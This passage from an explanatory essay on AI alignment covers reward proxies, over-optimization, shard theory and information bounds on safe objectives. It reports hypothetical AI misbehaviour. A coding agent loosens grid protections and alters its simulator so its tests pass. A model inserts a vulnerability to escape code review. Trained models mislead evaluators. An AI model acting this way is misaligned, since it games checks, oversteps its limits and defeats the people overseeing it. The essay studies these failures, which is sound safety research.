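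The theorem does not establish that human values are such a variable. Wentworth and Lorell note that some distributions have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. A person's behavior on one day may show that they dislike pain but not how they would judge an unfamiliar kind of mind, so separate observations may not each determine all of V.

The approximate version of the theorem also limits error only on average, because one variable having low entropy given the other means that little uncertainty about it remains on average. Two yes-or-no concepts that disagree at random in one case per million differ by only about 0.00002 bits on this measure, but an optimizer that searches for such cases could still find one.

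Yudkowsky expects a model's concepts to match people's fairly well for things like electrons, and less well for actions. He predicts in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), also by Wentworth, that the differences will be largest for concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, which he thinks include human values. Another commenter replies that a model has to represent human values to predict people, however different its own internals are. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's general position a 10–20% chance of being basically right, and considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable if it is.

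Both doubt that current training methods can reliably direct a model towards a chosen concept, even when the model already has that concept. Dragan's main worry is similar. Ten years earlier, she feared that a cleaning robot would not know to leave a house of cards standing. By 2024, Google's Gemini could answer whether the robot should, but developers had no method for extracting such knowledge and making it the optimization target.

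Dragan considers asking the model directly promising but unreliable. She asked a model whether it should make people think they were happy if giving them good lives was too costly. It said no when asked to answer yes or no and explain, but yes when asked for only yes or no. If such answers served as U, two nearly identical prompts would produce opposite scores, so U would have a very large slope under any distance that treats the prompts as close.

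### Agents that do not search for the highest score

In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, alignment researcher Alex Turner describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts and direct the agent's planning, including which plans it considers next. He rejects the picture of an agent that searches every plan for the one its values rate highest. Because the agent doesn't aim for high ratings from its shards, they don't have to rate every possible plan sensibly. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would also avoid plans that fool its values. For instance, someone who values learning has a reason to avoid anything that would merely convince them that they were learning.

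Turner denies the premise about extreme options. If an agent draws three plans from some source and picks the one it rates highest, each plan becomes at most three times as likely as it was under that source, as with best-of-N. But this limit protects the agent only if the source is safe. If training has already made the source produce high-scoring plans, a plan that was once one in a billion may be among the three. Quantilizers depend on their reference distribution in the same way.

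Self-protection helps an agent preserve whatever values it has. If training gave it a slightly wrong value, the agent would have the same reason to protect that one, so developers would still need some way to notice the error.

Turner's argument also addresses only one of the two places where a proxy can fail, the motives of a trained agent. The other is the score of a separate reward model, which developers often maximize during training and which best-of-N maximizes whenever it returns an answer. The earlier results on over-optimization concern these procedures, so they do not depend on the resulting agent's psychology.

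### The information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues formalize the fragility argument. In their model, an outcome is roughly a complete record of what the agent observes, and its true value lies between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

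The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value is the highest expected true value of any policy that contains no information about the true value function V or the environment. A robot controlled by an untrained network has such a policy, and it will probably fall over and do little harm. The primordial value is the highest expected true value from fully optimizing a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network would probably rearrange the world in ways people find worthless. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two values, at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value.

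In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is judged by a proxy based on outages and test results. Protective shutdowns cause most outages, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes its tests. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, with each outcome's attainability averaged over possible environments. If the agent's expected value reaches the safety threshold, then

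information about V in the proxy ≥ (1/p) · D(threshold ‖ primordial value + half its standard deviation)

Here D(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, and that V is independent of which outcomes are attainable.

A simple case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, but a policy chosen at random leads to a safe outcome 95% of the time. Each outcome has a random label from 1 to 1 billion, and the environment makes only the outcomes with exactly one label attainable, so each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The optimizer picks the highest-scoring outcome with that label.

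The designer doesn't know the label in advance, so the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of nearly all of the billion lists. Raising the chance of a safe top outcome from 0.1% to 90% takes at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.001), or about 8.5 bits, per list. Information about one list doesn't help with another, because their values are independent, so the total is at least 8.5 billion bits. Doing better on some lists and worse on others can't lower this total, because D is convex. Since a comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, people would need to make at least 8.5 billion comparisons.

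For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Terabytes per outcome seems too high, because the theorem counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome. If many outcomes are safe, that takes far fewer bits than describing a particular one. If one in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough. The 8.5 billion bits in the simple case come to about a gigabyte, which is small compared with the text that language models train on, though most of that text contains little information about unfamiliar outcomes.

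### When the values of outcomes are related

If the values of outcomes are independent, knowing one gives no information about any other, which smoothness and structure would provide. Human values are not independent in this way. Someone who dislikes one painful illness will almost certainly dislike a similar one.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells. V is constant within each cell and independent between cells. The bound is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this version may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If the world is deterministic and the outcomes within a cell are always attainable or unattainable together, a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the simple case still requires 8.5 billion bits.

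The bound is much lower if outcomes in the same cell are attainable independently. With a billion outcomes in a cell, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the probability that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound drops to about 13 bits. A cell such as "the patient recovers" includes outcomes that come about in very different ways, so the realistic figure probably lies between these extremes.

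Relations between cells can reduce the requirement further. Suppose outcomes have ten features with ten possible values each, and V is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. There are 10 billion outcomes, but 91 numbers determine V for all of them. At 20 bits per number, a proxy needs at most 1,820 bits of information about V.

The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information about actual human values. It might still apply to the outcomes that matter most, if people's judgments of familiar outcomes reveal little about very unfamiliar ones. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

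They also assume that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. If people could wait until they knew which label was attainable, they would need to specify a safe outcome on one list rather than on each of a billion, and the minimum in the simple case would fall from 8.5 billion bits to 8.5 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences during deployment for similar reasons, but people would still have to judge the attainable outcomes correctly before the agent brought one about.

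### Limited optimization with little information

Even a proxy that contains very little information about V can be useful under weak optimization. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' law. Their agent starts by choosing uniformly among the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. They prove that for any information budget above zero, some proxy within the budget and some amount of optimization pressure give a higher expected true value than the contemporary value. The proof assumes finite sets of outcomes and policies. It also assumes that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their actual value, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

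For weak pressure λ, the gain in V is approximately λ times the covariance between U and V across the starting policies. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.1, a pressure of 0.1 raises V by about 0.01. Any positive correlation is enough for some improvement, but the theorem does not guarantee a large improvement or establish how much pressure is safe.

### What a model's conduct can show

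Developers usually judge what a model has learned by how it behaves, and people may misjudge that behavior. Dragan describes a study in which researchers knew the true reward for a task and trained a model on human feedback. After training, evaluators rated the model higher even though it performed worse, because its work had become harder for them to judge. A developer who didn't know the true reward would have seen only the higher ratings.

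Even accurate judgments of a model's conduct don't measure the error of its value function, because very different value functions can lead to the same conduct given the options the model has. In the interval example from the first section, an agent that maximizes V and one that maximizes U both choose the right-hand end of any interval [−b, b] when b is at most 2.32. No behavioral test with those options could distinguish them, but at b = 5 the agent that maximizes U loses 9.24. Similarly, the conduct of an agent that can't modify its simulator doesn't show whether it would if it could.

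Dragan gives a hypothetical example in which developers reward a model when people deploy its code changes. While people review every change, a model that aims to get its changes deployed will act much like one that aims to write good code. If the developers later let the model run experiments without review, the best way to get many changes deployed may be to insert a vulnerability that lets it avoid review from then on.

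Bad conduct is also ambiguous. A model may behave badly in a new context because it has the wrong values, misunderstands the situation, or has no stable value function and responds to surface details, as the changing answers in Dragan's example suggest. These causes need different remedies, and counting failures doesn't distinguish between them.

A reward model is easier to examine than an agent's motives because it gives each option an explicit score. Developers can compare the score of the option the optimizer chose with people's judgment of that option. If an agent produces no such scores, developers would have to find its values in its internal activity. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth doubts that researchers would recognize a representation of human values even if they were looking at it, because they don't know what form it would take.
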